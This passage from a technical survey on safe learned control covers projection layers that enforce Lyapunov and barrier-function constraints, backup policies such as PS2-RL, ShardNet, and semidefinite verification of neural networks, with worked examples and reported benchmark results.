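*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) traces the problem to the coupling between the projection and the policy update. It avoids differentiating the projection by using a method based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which optimises over a convex set. For each state, the method finds the allowed action that lies furthest in the direction in which the estimated value increases, takes a small step from the current action towards it, and trains the network to reproduce the result. The set of allowed actions must be bounded for a furthest point to exist, so the half-space here would need actuator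 limits as well. According to *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023), other methods penalise proposals that violate the constraint, which still pushes the network's proposals back towards the allowed set.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO can avoid differentiating through the layer by treating it as part of the plant and adding the exploration noise to the proposed action. This only helps if some of the noisy proposals fall inside the allowed set. If the layer maps all of them to the same input, their returns give no information about which proposal was better.

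Donti and colleagues add the network's output to $Kx$, so a network with small outputs starts close to an allowed input. Their projected policies trained successfully, but on the cart-pole, which has one input, the projected planner did worse than the planner without the layer (9.7 against 3.6). Lost gradients may explain some of that gap, or the best allowed policy may be no better. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

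### Learning the Lyapunov function as well

Learning $V$ together with the policy can loosen the constraint, but a learned $V$ lacks the LMI's guarantee that an allowed input exists at every state. *FESSNC* (2024) trains a controller and a Lyapunov network with a penalty on violations of the decrease condition, then moves the controller into the stable domain with a closed-form approximation to the projection.

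The controller of Pauli and Barreau has nearly the same form as the ReLU layer. For a known plant $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, write $b = g(x)^\top \nabla V(x)$ for the effect of the input on $V$, and let $s(x)$ be the amount by which linear feedback $-Kx$ falls short of a required rate of decrease $\kappa(x)$. The input is

$$u = -Kx - \frac{b}{\|b\|^2 + \varepsilon}\,\max(s(x), 0).$$

The constant $\varepsilon > 0$ prevents division by zero where $b$ vanishes, but it also leaves a fraction $\varepsilon/(\|b\|^2 + \varepsilon)$ of the shortfall uncorrected. Training adjusts $V$ and $\kappa$ to make this remainder small. The architecture of the Lyapunov network keeps $V$ positive away from the target for any weights. If the remainder is below $\kappa$ everywhere outside a small ball in which linear feedback suffices, $V$ still decreases and the loop is globally stable.

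That condition has to be verified after training, and Pauli and Barreau have not yet done so formally. They checked it on a grid and found violations only near the target. In simulation, their controller converged from all 24 starting points on both plants, for all five random seeds. The required rate $\kappa$ strongly affected the inputs. On the Van der Pol oscillator, one setting brought the state to the target in 6 seconds with a peak input of 8,614, and a gentler one took 12.6 seconds with a peak of 29.

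*Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) applies the projection to a learned model of the plant rather than to the action. It trains the model, the controller and $V$ together, and alters the model's predictions so that $V$ always decreases under the controller. The resulting proof is about the model, and applies to the real plant only as far as the model is accurate.

One can also keep the quadratic function and the LMI but let $P$ and $K$ vary with the plant. *LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) trains a network that takes the matrices of a linear plant and outputs a Lyapunov matrix and a gain. The network's final layer projects these outputs onto the solutions of the LMI. It alternately restores the linear relation between the unknowns and the matrix in the LMI, and sets the negative eigenvalues of that matrix to zero. Implicit differentiation again supplies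 the gradient.

The iterations converge to a solution of the LMI, but a finite number of them may not reach it. Tang and colleagues tested the method on two-state plants that were more unstable than those in training. A network that had only a penalty for violations violated the LMI on 79 per cent of these plants, and its gain produced an unstable loop on 57 per cent. With 4,000 iterations of the layer, 3.4 per cent of the outputs still violated the LMI, but no loop was unstable. The computation took 2.6 milliseconds per plant, about half as long as solving the SDP from scratch. One eigenvalue calculation detects a violation, so a controller could reject the faulty outputs and call the solver only for those plants.

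## Correcting each action so that the state stays in a safe set

A projection layer can enforce safety in nearly the same way as stability. The engineer replaces the Lyapunov function, which must decrease, with a function $h$ that is nonnegative on a set $C$ of acceptable states and negative outside it. The layer then keeps $h$ from becoming negative. Because the state may move anywhere inside $C$, the layer can leave the policy's actions unchanged most of the time.

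The usual setting is a control-affine plant,

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

which may be nonlinear in the state but is linear in the input. The function $h$ is a control barrier function for $C$ if, at every state in $C$, some input within the actuator limits $U$ satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The first term is the rate of change of $h$. With the common choice $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the condition reads $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$ and integrates to $h(x(t)) \ge h(x(0))\,e^{-\gamma t}$. A trajectory that starts in $C$ therefore never leaves it, and if $C$ contains no forbidden state, the loop is safe. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly, but on the boundary it may not fall at all. Dawson and colleagues add that if the condition also holds outside $C$, a state that starts there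 converges to $C$.

At a given state, everything in the condition except $u$ is a known number. With $a = g(x)^\top\nabla h(x)$ and $b = -\nabla h(x)^\top f(x) - \alpha(h(x))$, it becomes $a^\top u \ge b$, which is a half-space of inputs. The layer takes the network's proposal $\hat u$ and solves the quadratic program

$$\min_{u \in U}\ \|u - \hat u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^\top u \ge b.$$

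Without actuator limits, the solution is the same single-ReLU correction as for the Lyapunov half-space. Any limits belong in the optimization program as constraints because, with several inputs, clipping the corrected input afterwards can push it back out of the half-space.

Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall. Its state is the distance $d$ to the wall in metres and the speed $v$ towards it in metres per second, with $\dot d = -v$, $\dot v = u$ and $|u| \le 1$. Full braking stops the cart in $v^2/2$ metres, so we take $h = d - v^2/2$, the distance left over after an emergency stop. While $v > 0$, $\dot h = -v - vu$, and for $\gamma = 1$ the barrier condition becomes $u \le h/v - 1$. At $d = 3$ and $v = 2$, $h = 1$ and the bound is $-0.5$, so the layer changes a proposal of $0.3$ to $-0.5$ and leaves a proposal of $-0.8$ unchanged. At the same speed and $d = 10$, the bound is 3, which is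 above the motor's limit, so the layer leaves every proposal unchanged. At $d = 2$ the bound is $-1$, which allows only full braking.

Keeping the cart safe does not ensure that it reaches its target. Dawson and colleagues describe an optimization program that combines a barrier constraint for safety with a Lyapunov constraint for progress. The barrier constraint must hold, but a slack variable allows the Lyapunov constraint to be violated at a penalty, so the state may stop approaching the target when safety requires it. The closed loop can deadlock if no safe direction leads closer to the target, for instance when an obstacle lies directly in the way.

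### Earlier safety layers

Dalal and colleagues added a linear safety layer to a deep reinforcement learning policy without a plant model in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018). They fitted a network to logged transitions to predict the change in each safety signal as a linear function of the action. Their closed-form correction assumes that at most one constraint is active at a time. They did not bound the prediction error or prove that a safe action would still exist at the next state.

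Cheng and colleagues (2019) brought barrier functions into reinforcement learning. They assumed a known barrier function and a partly known control-affine model, and estimated the rest of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that supplies error bars. Their guarantee holds with high probability, but the optimization program that corrects each action includes a slack variable, which relaxes the constraint in states where the actuators cannot meet it. BarrierNet (Xiao and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of program into a differentiable network layer with trainable parameters that set how early the constraint takes effect. It needs a plant model and a safety function, and its guarantee holds only while the program has a solution.

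HardNet (Min and Azizan, 2024) uses such a layer as a general tool for neural networks. Its HardNet-Cvx version, also a differentiable optimisation layer, replaces the network's proposed output with the nearest point in a convex set $K(x)$ of allowed outputs, which can vary with the input $x$. This guarantees an allowed output provided that $K(x)$ is nonempty for every input.

The main theorem about HardNet-Cvx states that if networks without the layer can approximate every function in some class, then networks with the layer can approximate every function in that class that obeys the constraint. This holds because projection never moves a proposal further from an allowed point, which is also why corrected inputs stayed close to $Kx$ in the previous section. A network that comes close to an allowed policy without the layer therefore comes at least as close with it, so the layer excludes no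 allowed policy. The theorem doesn't establish whether training finds a good policy or how many good policies $K(x)$ allows.

### When no available action is allowed

The most serious objection to safety layers is that the set of allowed actions may be empty. Suppose the cart's engineer had chosen the obvious function, $h = d$. Its derivative, $-v$, doesn't contain the input, so the motor can't change whether the condition $-v \ge -\gamma d$ holds in the current state. At $d = 1$ and $v = 2$, the cart has not yet hit the wall, but it needs 2 metres to stop and has only 1, so no layer can prevent the collision. The layer should have acted earlier, but a function that describes only the forbidden region doesn't show when braking must begin.

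High-order barrier functions remove part of the difficulty by differentiating $h$ until an input appears, but this can still leave out other inputs that matter. For a quadrotor under a ceiling, thrust appears in the second derivative of the altitude, but the commands that rotate the vehicle appear only in a higher derivative. A second-order condition therefore constrains only thrust, and the filter cannot rotate the vehicle to keep it below the ceiling.

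One approach is to compute a control-invariant set in advance, in which every state has an available input that keeps the state inside. The function $d - v^2/2$ describes such a set, because full braking makes $\dot h = 0$, which always satisfies the barrier condition. For plants without a simple formula, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can approximate the largest such set on a grid of states, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Sum-of-squares optimisation searches for a polynomial $h$ with an SDP. It also scales poorly, and it often finds sets much smaller than the largest one.

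The other reply is to carry a backup policy that can always bring the plant to rest somewhere safe, and to check by simulation that it would still succeed. Let $S$ be the set of states that are not forbidden and $B$ a small invariant set inside it, with a known controller that keeps the state in $B$. The backup policy $\pi_b$ steers the state to $B$ and then hands over to that controller. Let $\Phi_t(x)$ be the state after $t$ seconds of the backup policy from $x$, and define

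$$C_T = \{x : \Phi_T(x) \in B \ \text{ and } \ \Phi_t(x) \in S \text{ for all } 0 \le t \le T\}.$$

This set is control-invariant because, from any state in it, the backup policy brings the plant to $B$ within $T$ seconds and keeps it there. The set doesn't need an explicit formula, because simulating the backup policy for $T$ seconds determines whether the current state belongs to it.

For the cart, with full braking as the backup and a long enough horizon, the smallest distance to the wall during the simulation is $d - v^2/2$, the same function as before. A backup that brakes at half strength needs $v^2$ metres to stop. The state $d = 3$, $v = 2$ then falls outside $C_T$, although it is safe because full braking would stop the cart in 2 metres. A weaker backup policy therefore makes the whole controller more conservative. A longer horizon enlarges $C_T$, but it also lengthens the simulation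 and adds constraints to the program.

### Learning the backup policy

Engineers usually design backup policies by hand. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, a two-phase method that trains one instead. In the first phase, a policy receives a reward of 1 when it first enters $B$, and nothing if it enters the forbidden region before that. With a discount factor $\beta$, a safe arrival after $N$ steps is worth $\beta^N$, so training favours policies that arrive safely and soon. The learned policy needs no verification, because if it fails from some state, the simulation exposes the failure and that state does not belong to $C_T$.

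The small set $B$ does need a proof. It is an ellipsoid around an equilibrium, paired with a linear controller that has a quadratic Lyapunov function. Yun and colleagues prove that a small enough ellipsoid is invariant and that the controller's inputs stay within the actuator limits inside it, if the equilibrium state and its input lie strictly within their limits and linear feedback can stabilise the linearised plant.

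In the second phase, the backup policy is fixed and the task policy trains through a projection layer. The layer keeps the backup available by asking how the present input would change the simulated future. Let $\Psi_t = \partial\Phi_t/\partial x$ be the sensitivity of the simulated state to the present state, and let $f_b(x) = f(x) + g(x)\pi_b(x)$. If $h_S$ is nonnegative exactly on $S$, the layer requires

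$$\nabla h_S(\Phi_t)^\top\big[\Psi_t\,(f(x) + g(x)u) - f_b(\Phi_t)\big] + \alpha_S(h_S(\Phi_t)) \ge 0$$

for every $t$ between 0 and $T$, and a similar inequality that keeps the end of the simulation inside $B$. The simulation does not depend on $u$, so each inequality is linear in the input and the layer is still a quadratic program.

The backup action satisfies these inequalities at every state in $C_T$. If the plant follows the backup policy now, the predicted state for any fixed clock time does not change, so the square bracket is zero. The inequality then reduces to $\alpha_S(h_S(\Phi_t)) \ge 0$, which holds because the simulated state is in $S$. At the end of the simulation, the known controller keeps the state in $B$. The layer therefore has a solution within the actuator limits at every state in $C_T$.

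The safety theorem guarantees that the state never leaves $S$, whatever the task network's weights, if the model is exact and deterministic, the limits $U$ are convex, every starting state lies in $C_T$, and the layer enforces the exact constraints.

The implementation departs from these assumptions by checking the simulation at finitely many times and holding each input for 20 or 50 milliseconds. Yun and colleagues rely on earlier results that justify both approximations when the dynamics are regular and the control rate is high enough. The sensitivities also require a differentiable backup trajectory, but switching between the learned policy and the linear controller at the edge of $B$ can make the trajectory non-differentiable. The invariance of $B$ depends on the linearisation error. For the ellipsoids in their experiments, Yun and colleagues check the actuator limits and the safe set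 but report no bound on this error.

### Tests on a unicycle and a quadrotor

Yun and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a unicycle and a quadrotor, using reference trajectories chosen to leave the safe set. The unicycle has three state variables and must stay within 1.8 metres of the lane centre while tracking a sine wave with an amplitude of 2.5 metres. The quadrotor has ten state variables and four inputs, and must stay below 3 metres while tracking a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres.

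The baselines without a proof use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a small, large or adaptive penalty for violations (the adaptive version is SAC-Lagrangian). Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits the expected number of violations. CBF-RL filters actions with an explicit barrier function, which comes from sum-of-squares optimisation for the unicycle and is of the high-order type for the quadrotor. Like PS2-RL, model predictive shielding simulates a learned recovery policy, but it switches to that policy instead of correcting the action. The last two rows show PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy and with a learned one. Errors are root-mean-square distances from the reference, averaged over the middle half of ten training runs, and each safety figure comes from 10,000 episodes.

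| Policy | Unicycle: lateral error (m) | Unicycle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error (m) | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, small penalty | 0.53 | 1.8% | 1.00 | 47.3% |
| SAC, large penalty | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 | 30.0% | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 | 64.2% | 10.62 | 70.0% |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 | 97.8% | 1.99 | 100% |
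| PS2-RL, designed backup | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because they differ only in the backup policy. For the unicycle, the learned backup recovered safely within one second from 33 per cent of a grid of states, compared with 23 per cent for the designed backup. For the quadrotor, the learned backup raised recovery within two seconds from 60 to 84 per cent of the sampled states, and from 35.5 to 69.3 per cent of those near the ceiling. The vehicle needs these states near the ceiling to follow the loop closely, so it is plausible that the error fell by more than half. In a separate unicycle test with a three-second horizon, the learned backup covered 98 per cent of the largest control-invariant set, computed by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability at one speed.

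SAC with a large penalty also had no violations on the unicycle, so ten thousand episodes without a violation are not enough to distinguish a policy that is proven safe from one that was only trained with a penalty for violations. On the quadrotor, the same method exceeded the ceiling in about 0.1 per cent of episodes, by at most 4 millimetres. Its larger drawback was its tracking error, which was about twice that of PS2-RL on both plants.

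The quadrotor test is the strongest evidence for the method, because ten state variables are too many for a grid to be practical. Adding two side walls raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312, but the computing time per action rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. However, the quadrotor always started within 0.1 metres per axis of one point, no constraint kept it off the ground, and its dynamics were exactly those in the layer. A gust could carry a real vehicle out of $C_T$, where the backup action is no longer guaranteed to be allowed. The robust LMI of Donti and colleagues guarantees an allowed input under every disturbance within its bound, but it doesn't account for actuator limits. PS2-RL handles these limits but not disturbances, and Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

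### Training through the layer or adding it afterwards

Since the safety theorem holds for any task network, an engineer could train without the layer and add it only at deployment. That would be simpler and much faster, as training the quadrotor policy through the layer took 12.75 hours on one graphics processor. Yun and colleagues tested this option on the quadrotor, as well as the reverse, training with the layer and removing it at deployment. They used the policy that tracked best among the ten they had trained.

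A tracking policy trained without the layer was safe in all 1,000 episodes when the layer was added at deployment. The policy trained through the layer was equally safe and tracked better. Its position error was 45 per cent lower, its velocity error was 0.63 metres per second instead of 1.12, and its attitude error was 0.26 radians instead of 0.45. The nearest allowed action changes the present input least, but it isn't necessarily good for the rest of the manoeuvre. A policy that trains with the layer can learn to approach the ceiling differently.

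The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. The other policy started from the ordinary one and trained for another 1.5 million steps, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Choosing the best of ten runs probably also inflates the result. Model predictive shielding, whose task policy is trained without the shield, had more than three times the position error of PS2-RL on the quadrotor. This also suggests that training with the shield helps, although the two methods differ in other ways.

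When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the trained policy, the policy exceeded the ceiling in every episode, by 0.49 metres on average, almost as far as the reference loop does. Its position error also rose from 0.50 to 0.84 metres. The network had learned to propose actions that are good after the layer corrects them, rather than to avoid the ceiling. An engineer who trains through the layer must therefore keep it at deployment, and a fault in the solver would expose a network that is unsafe by itself.

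Training through the layer also reintroduces the gradient loss described in the previous section. The quadrotor's four inputs reduce the problem, because a single active constraint still leaves gradients in three directions. The solver also differentiates a slightly relaxed version of the program, which probably preserves some gradient at the boundary. Yun and colleagues do not test either effect separately.

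### Allowed actions in separate pieces

A robot that meets a post can pass it on the left or on the right, but the average of the two is a collision. In discrete time, the allowed actions can form several separate pieces, and a convex projection cannot represent them. Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, extend HardNet to a union of polyhedra,

$$P(x) = \bigcup_i \{u : A_i(x)\,u \le b_i(x)\}.$$

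A second network estimates the distance from the proposal to each piece, so the controller doesn't have to solve a quadratic program for each one. The method then gives each piece a score of 0 if it contains the proposal, 1 if it is empty at this state, and otherwise a number strictly between 0 and 1 that grows with the estimated distance. HardNet's projection moves the proposal to the piece with the lowest score. If at least one piece is nonempty, the lowest score is below 1, so the chosen piece is nonempty and the output lies in the union for all weights of both networks. If the second network is badly trained, the method may choose a distant piece, which harms performance but not safety.

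To turn this into a safe controller, Chung and Kousik assume a known discrete-time plant that is piecewise affine, meaning that its states and inputs divide into polyhedral regions and the next state is a linear function plus a constant in each. They also assume a control-invariant set $X$ that is a union of polyhedra. The inputs that send the present state into $X$ then form another union of polyhedra, which they compute exactly. Under these assumptions, a loop that starts in $X$ stays there for every choice of weights. The assumption about $X$ guarantees that a suitable input always exists, but they acknowledge that it is hard to satisfy for anything but simple plants.

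The ShardNet experiments use a double integrator, which has two state variables and the same dynamics as the cart. The controllers learned to imitate a linear control law rather than to maximise a reward. With a safe set of two polyhedra, an unconstrained network matched the law almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of $8 \times 10^{-6}$, but the state often left the set. Chung and Kousik's earlier method, which retrains an unsafe network until it passes verification, ended with an error of 0.8. ShardNet had an error of 0.3 and was safe before training began.

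In another experiment, a neural network represented the safe set, and the number of polyhedra rose to between 5,325 and 13,251. Such a network must be verified before its set can be treated as invariant. None of 3,000 trajectories failed with two verified networks, but with an unverified one, 20 trajectories violated the safety constraint and 5 reached a state with no allowed input.

Chung and Kousik suggest that an unverified set may be good enough where a failure rate of about 1 per cent is tolerable. But their trajectories lasted only ten steps, and longer ones would give more chances to fail. A projection layer also makes errors in the set more likely to matter, because it moves every rejected proposal to the boundary, where a learned function is most likely to be wrong. A safety margin inside the boundary reduces this risk but does not remove it. If all the pieces are empty, every score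 equals 1, so the controller can detect the problem at once but still has no action to apply. Chung and Kousik conclude that ShardNet would then need a backup policy too.

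## Bounding a neural network with quadratic constraints

A projection layer works with any network, but the controller has to run it at every control step. The alternative is to analyse the network once, after training, and then let it control the plant without a projection layer. The proof must account for the network's nonlinearity. Each ReLU neuron is either on (its output equals its input) or off (its output is zero), so a network with 100 of them has up to $2^{100}$ on/off combinations to check.

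Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019; journal version 2022) avoid this enumeration in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. They replace each activation function with quadratic inequalities that its input and output satisfy. The resulting relaxed network allows every behaviour of the real network, along with some others. Any property that holds for the relaxed network therefore holds for the real one, but a proof can fail because of behaviour that the real network never shows.

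### The inequalities an activation function satisfies

Let $z$ be the input of a neuron and $h = \varphi(z)$ its output. If the graph of $\varphi$ lies between the lines $\alpha z$ and $\beta z$, then

$$(h - \alpha z)(h - \beta z) \le 0.$$

This is a sector bound, the same wedge used to prove stability for the scalar plant, but applied to one neuron instead of the whole policy. ReLU and tanh satisfy it with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. It describes them only loosely, because a neuron whose output is always zero also satisfies it.

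Slope restriction compares two points on the graph, $(z, h)$ and $(z', h')$:

$$\big(h - h' - \alpha(z - z')\big)\big(h - h' - \beta(z - z')\big) \le 0.$$

If an activation function is slope-restricted, the line through any two points on its graph has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ equals 0.5 at zero, so it has no useful sector bound through the origin, but its slopes lie between 0 and 0.25. If $(z', h')$ is a known point on the graph, such as the neuron's input and output when the plant is at its target, slope restriction gives a sector bound centred on that point.

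A network usually applies the same function in every neuron. The input-output pairs of neurons $i$ and $j$ are therefore two points on the same graph, and the slope inequality holds between them as well. If two ReLU neurons both receive the input 1, their sector bounds allow one to output 0 and the other 1, but the slope inequality forces their outputs to be equal. A network with $n$ neurons has $n(n-1)/2$ such pairs.

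Some activation functions also have bounded values. A sigmoid output lies between 0 and 1, which gives $h(1-h) \ge 0$. For ReLU, three conditions describe the function exactly:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h(h - z) = 0.$$

The equation says that $h$ is either 0 or $z$, and the inequalities select the larger of the two.

### Tighter constraints from interval bounds

These constraints hold for every possible neuron input. If the state stays within a known region, each neuron receives only a limited range of inputs, and tighter constraints apply. Interval bound propagation finds these ranges cheaply. If the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, the neuron inputs $Wx + b$ lie between

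$$Wc + b - |W|r \quad \text{and} \quad Wc + b + |W|r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the activation function to both ends gives a box for the next layer. The intervals can be too wide because the method ignores dependence between neurons. For $x$ between −1 and 1, it bounds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ between −1 and 1, although the difference is always zero.

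If the interval contains no negative numbers, a ReLU neuron is always on and $h = z$. If it contains only negative numbers, $h = 0$. Only neurons whose interval contains both negative and positive numbers still need a relaxation. For smooth functions, the interval narrows the slope limits, as Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) show in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*. The slope of tanh ranges from 0 to 1 overall, but for inputs between 1 and 2 it stays between about 0.07 and 0.42.

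### One matrix inequality for the whole network

Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$z = W^0x + b^0, \qquad h = \varphi(z), \qquad f(x) = W^1h + b^1,$$

and collect its signals in the vector $\xi = (x, h, 1)$. The final 1 lets a quadratic form in $\xi$ include linear and constant terms. The proof needs three quadratic forms, one each for the inputs, the neurons and the specification.

If each input $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, then $\sum_i \gamma_i (x_i - l_i)(u_i - x_i) \ge 0$ for any multipliers $\gamma_i \ge 0$. A matrix $P$ represents this sum, and a matrix $Q$ represents the weighted sum of the activation constraints, written so that every term is nonnegative. Multipliers must be nonnegative for inequalities but can have either sign for equations. A matrix $S$ represents the specification, written as an expression that must be at most zero. For example, $c^\top f(x) - d \le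 0$ limits a combination of outputs to at most $d$.

Since $z$ and $f(x)$ are linear in $\xi$, there are constant matrices $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ for which $R_1\xi = (x, 1)$, $R_2\xi = (z, h, 1)$ and $R_3\xi = (x, f(x), 1)$. All three forms then become quadratic forms in $\xi$, with the matrices

$$M_{\rm in}(P) = R_1^\top P R_1, \qquad M_{\rm mid}(Q) = R_2^\top Q R_2, \qquad M_{\rm out}(S) = R_3^\top S R_3.$$

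The theorem of Fazlyab and colleagues states that the network meets the specification for every permitted input if some choice of multipliers satisfies

$$M_{\rm in}(P) + M_{\rm mid}(Q) + M_{\rm out}(S) \preceq 0.$$

This is the S-procedure applied to a network. For a permitted $x$ and the network's actual hidden outputs $h$, the input and neuron forms are nonnegative. The three forms sum to at most zero, so the specification form is at most zero. For a deeper network, $\xi$ contains the outputs of all hidden layers and the argument is the same.

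The matrix inequality is linear in the multipliers and $d$, so an SDP solver can search for the multipliers that give the smallest upper limit the constraints can prove.

### A network with one hidden neuron

In this example, the policy $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$ controls the scalar plant $x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)$. Its output is $-x$ when $x \ge -1$ and 1 when $x < -1$. With $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, the next state is $x^+ = 1.2x + 1 - h$. We will show that every state between −2 and 2 moves to a state between −1.4 and 0.4.

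For the lower limit, the specification is $-1.4 - x^+ \le 0$, which is $h - 1.2x - 2.4 \le 0$. Give the input constraint $(2+x)(2-x) \ge 0$ the multiplier 0.3 and the sector bound $h(x + 1 - h) \ge 0$ the multiplier 1. The sum of the three forms is

$$0.3(4 - x^2) + h(x+1-h) + (h - 1.2x - 2.4) = \xi^\top \begin{bmatrix} -0.3 & 0.5 & -0.6 \\ 0.5 & -1 & 1 \\ -0.6 & 1 & -1.2 \end{bmatrix} \xi .$$

Completing the square turns this into

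$$-\Big(h - \frac{x+2}{2}\Big)^2 - 0.05\,(x+2)^2,$$

which is never positive. The matrix is therefore negative semidefinite, and $x^+ \ge -1.4$. The limit is exact, because $x = -2$ moves to −1.4.

The sector bound is too weak to prove the upper limit. At $x = 2$ it allows $h = 0$, which would put the next state at 3.4. The ReLU condition $h \ge x + 1$ rules out $h = 0$ and gives $x^+ \le 0.2x \le 0.4$. The interval from −2 to 2 is therefore invariant.

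Interval bounds matter if the initial state $x$ is between −1 and 1 instead. The next state is then $0.2x$, which is never below −0.2. Without interval bounds, the best lower limit we can prove with the LMI is about −0.38, even with all three ReLU conditions. These conditions describe the ReLU exactly, but the S-procedure loses accuracy when it combines several constraints. Interval bound propagation shows that the neuron's input lies between 0 and 2, so the neuron is always on and $h = x + 1$. The limit of −0.2 follows.

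### Accuracy and solving time in 2019

Fazlyab and colleagues tested their method, DeepSDP, on random ReLU networks, using a personal computer with five cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. In the main comparison, the networks had ten inputs, each within 0.2 of 1, and the task was to bound the single output from above. They also compared an earlier semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and a linear-programming relaxation by Wong and Kolter. Mixed-integer programming, which uses a binary variable to represent whether each neuron is on or off, gave the exact maximum for networks with one or two hidden layers. Each row gives averages over 100 networks.

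| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP bound | Earlier SDP bound | Linear bound | Exact time (s) | DeepSDP time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 26.0 | 8.3 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | – | 34.2 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | – | 79.0 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 | – | 164.6 |

With two hidden layers, the DeepSDP bound was about 24 per cent above the exact maximum. The linear bound was nearly four times the maximum but took negligible time to compute. With five layers, DeepSDP's bound was 18 per cent lower than the earlier SDP's and took 165 seconds to compute rather than 208. Without exact values for the deeper networks, we can't tell how much of the growth in the bounds comes from the networks and how much from the relaxation.

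Part of the gain came from the constraints between pairs of neurons. Those that linked different layers tightened the bounds, but Fazlyab and colleagues saw no benefit from pairs within the same layer. Most pairs were redundant, though there was no way to tell in advance which ones.

They also analysed a neural controller for an unstable linear plant with two state variables. The network had hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and learned from 6,284 sampled states to imitate a model predictive controller. The input had to stay between −1 and 1, and the analysis included this limit exactly by representing it as two extra ReLU layers. The largest invariant box they could certify kept both state variables within 0.65 of zero, while the state limits allowed them to be within 5.

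Most of this apparent conservatism comes from the plant and the choice of a box. At the corner where both variables equal $\epsilon$, the first variable becomes $2.4\epsilon + u$ at the next step. Since $u \ge -1$, it can stay at or below $\epsilon$ only if $\epsilon \le 0.714$. So no controller with the same input limit could make a much larger box invariant.

### What verification tools can do now

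Verification tools have since become much more powerful. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The time limit averaged a little over two minutes, and the benchmark networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million.

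Like most of the leading tools, α,β-CROWN doesn't use semidefinite programming. It encloses each neuron between two straight lines and passes these linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for example one where an undecided neuron is on and one where it is off, and bounds each case separately. A deliberately simple entry without this splitting proved only 544 properties, but it also ran without a graphics processor.

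The largest networks in the competition classify images, and many of those problems concern small changes to a single image, but a control certificate usually has to hold over a whole region of states. The networks in the two benchmarks for such certificates have at most six inputs and a few thousand parameters. Software errors are also a concern, since Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Rounding errors can also change the verdict when a network barely meets its specification.

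### The Lipschitz constant

Quadratic constraints can also limit how strongly a network reacts to changes in its input. For two different inputs $x$ and $y$, the ratio

$$\frac{\|f(x) - f(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}$$

measures how much the output changes per unit of change in the input. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest number that this ratio never exceeds. It is NP-hard to compute exactly, as Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, point out. A quick upper bound for ReLU or tanh networks is the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices, but it is usually loose.

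Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain a better bound from an SDP known as LipSDP. They compare two runs of the same network, with inputs $x$ and $y$, and apply slope restriction to the change in each neuron. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the runs. For one hidden layer with slopes between 0 and 1, LipSDP minimises $\rho$ subject to

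$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W^{0\top} T \\ T W^0 & -2T + W^{1\top}W^1 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

where $T$ is diagonal and holds one multiplier $t_i \ge 0$ per neuron. Multiplying by $(\Delta x, \Delta h)$ on both sides gives

$$\|\Delta f\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 + 2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta h_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta h_i) \le 0.$$

Slope restriction makes every term of the sum nonnegative, so $\|\Delta f\| \le \sqrt{\rho}\,\|\Delta x\|$.

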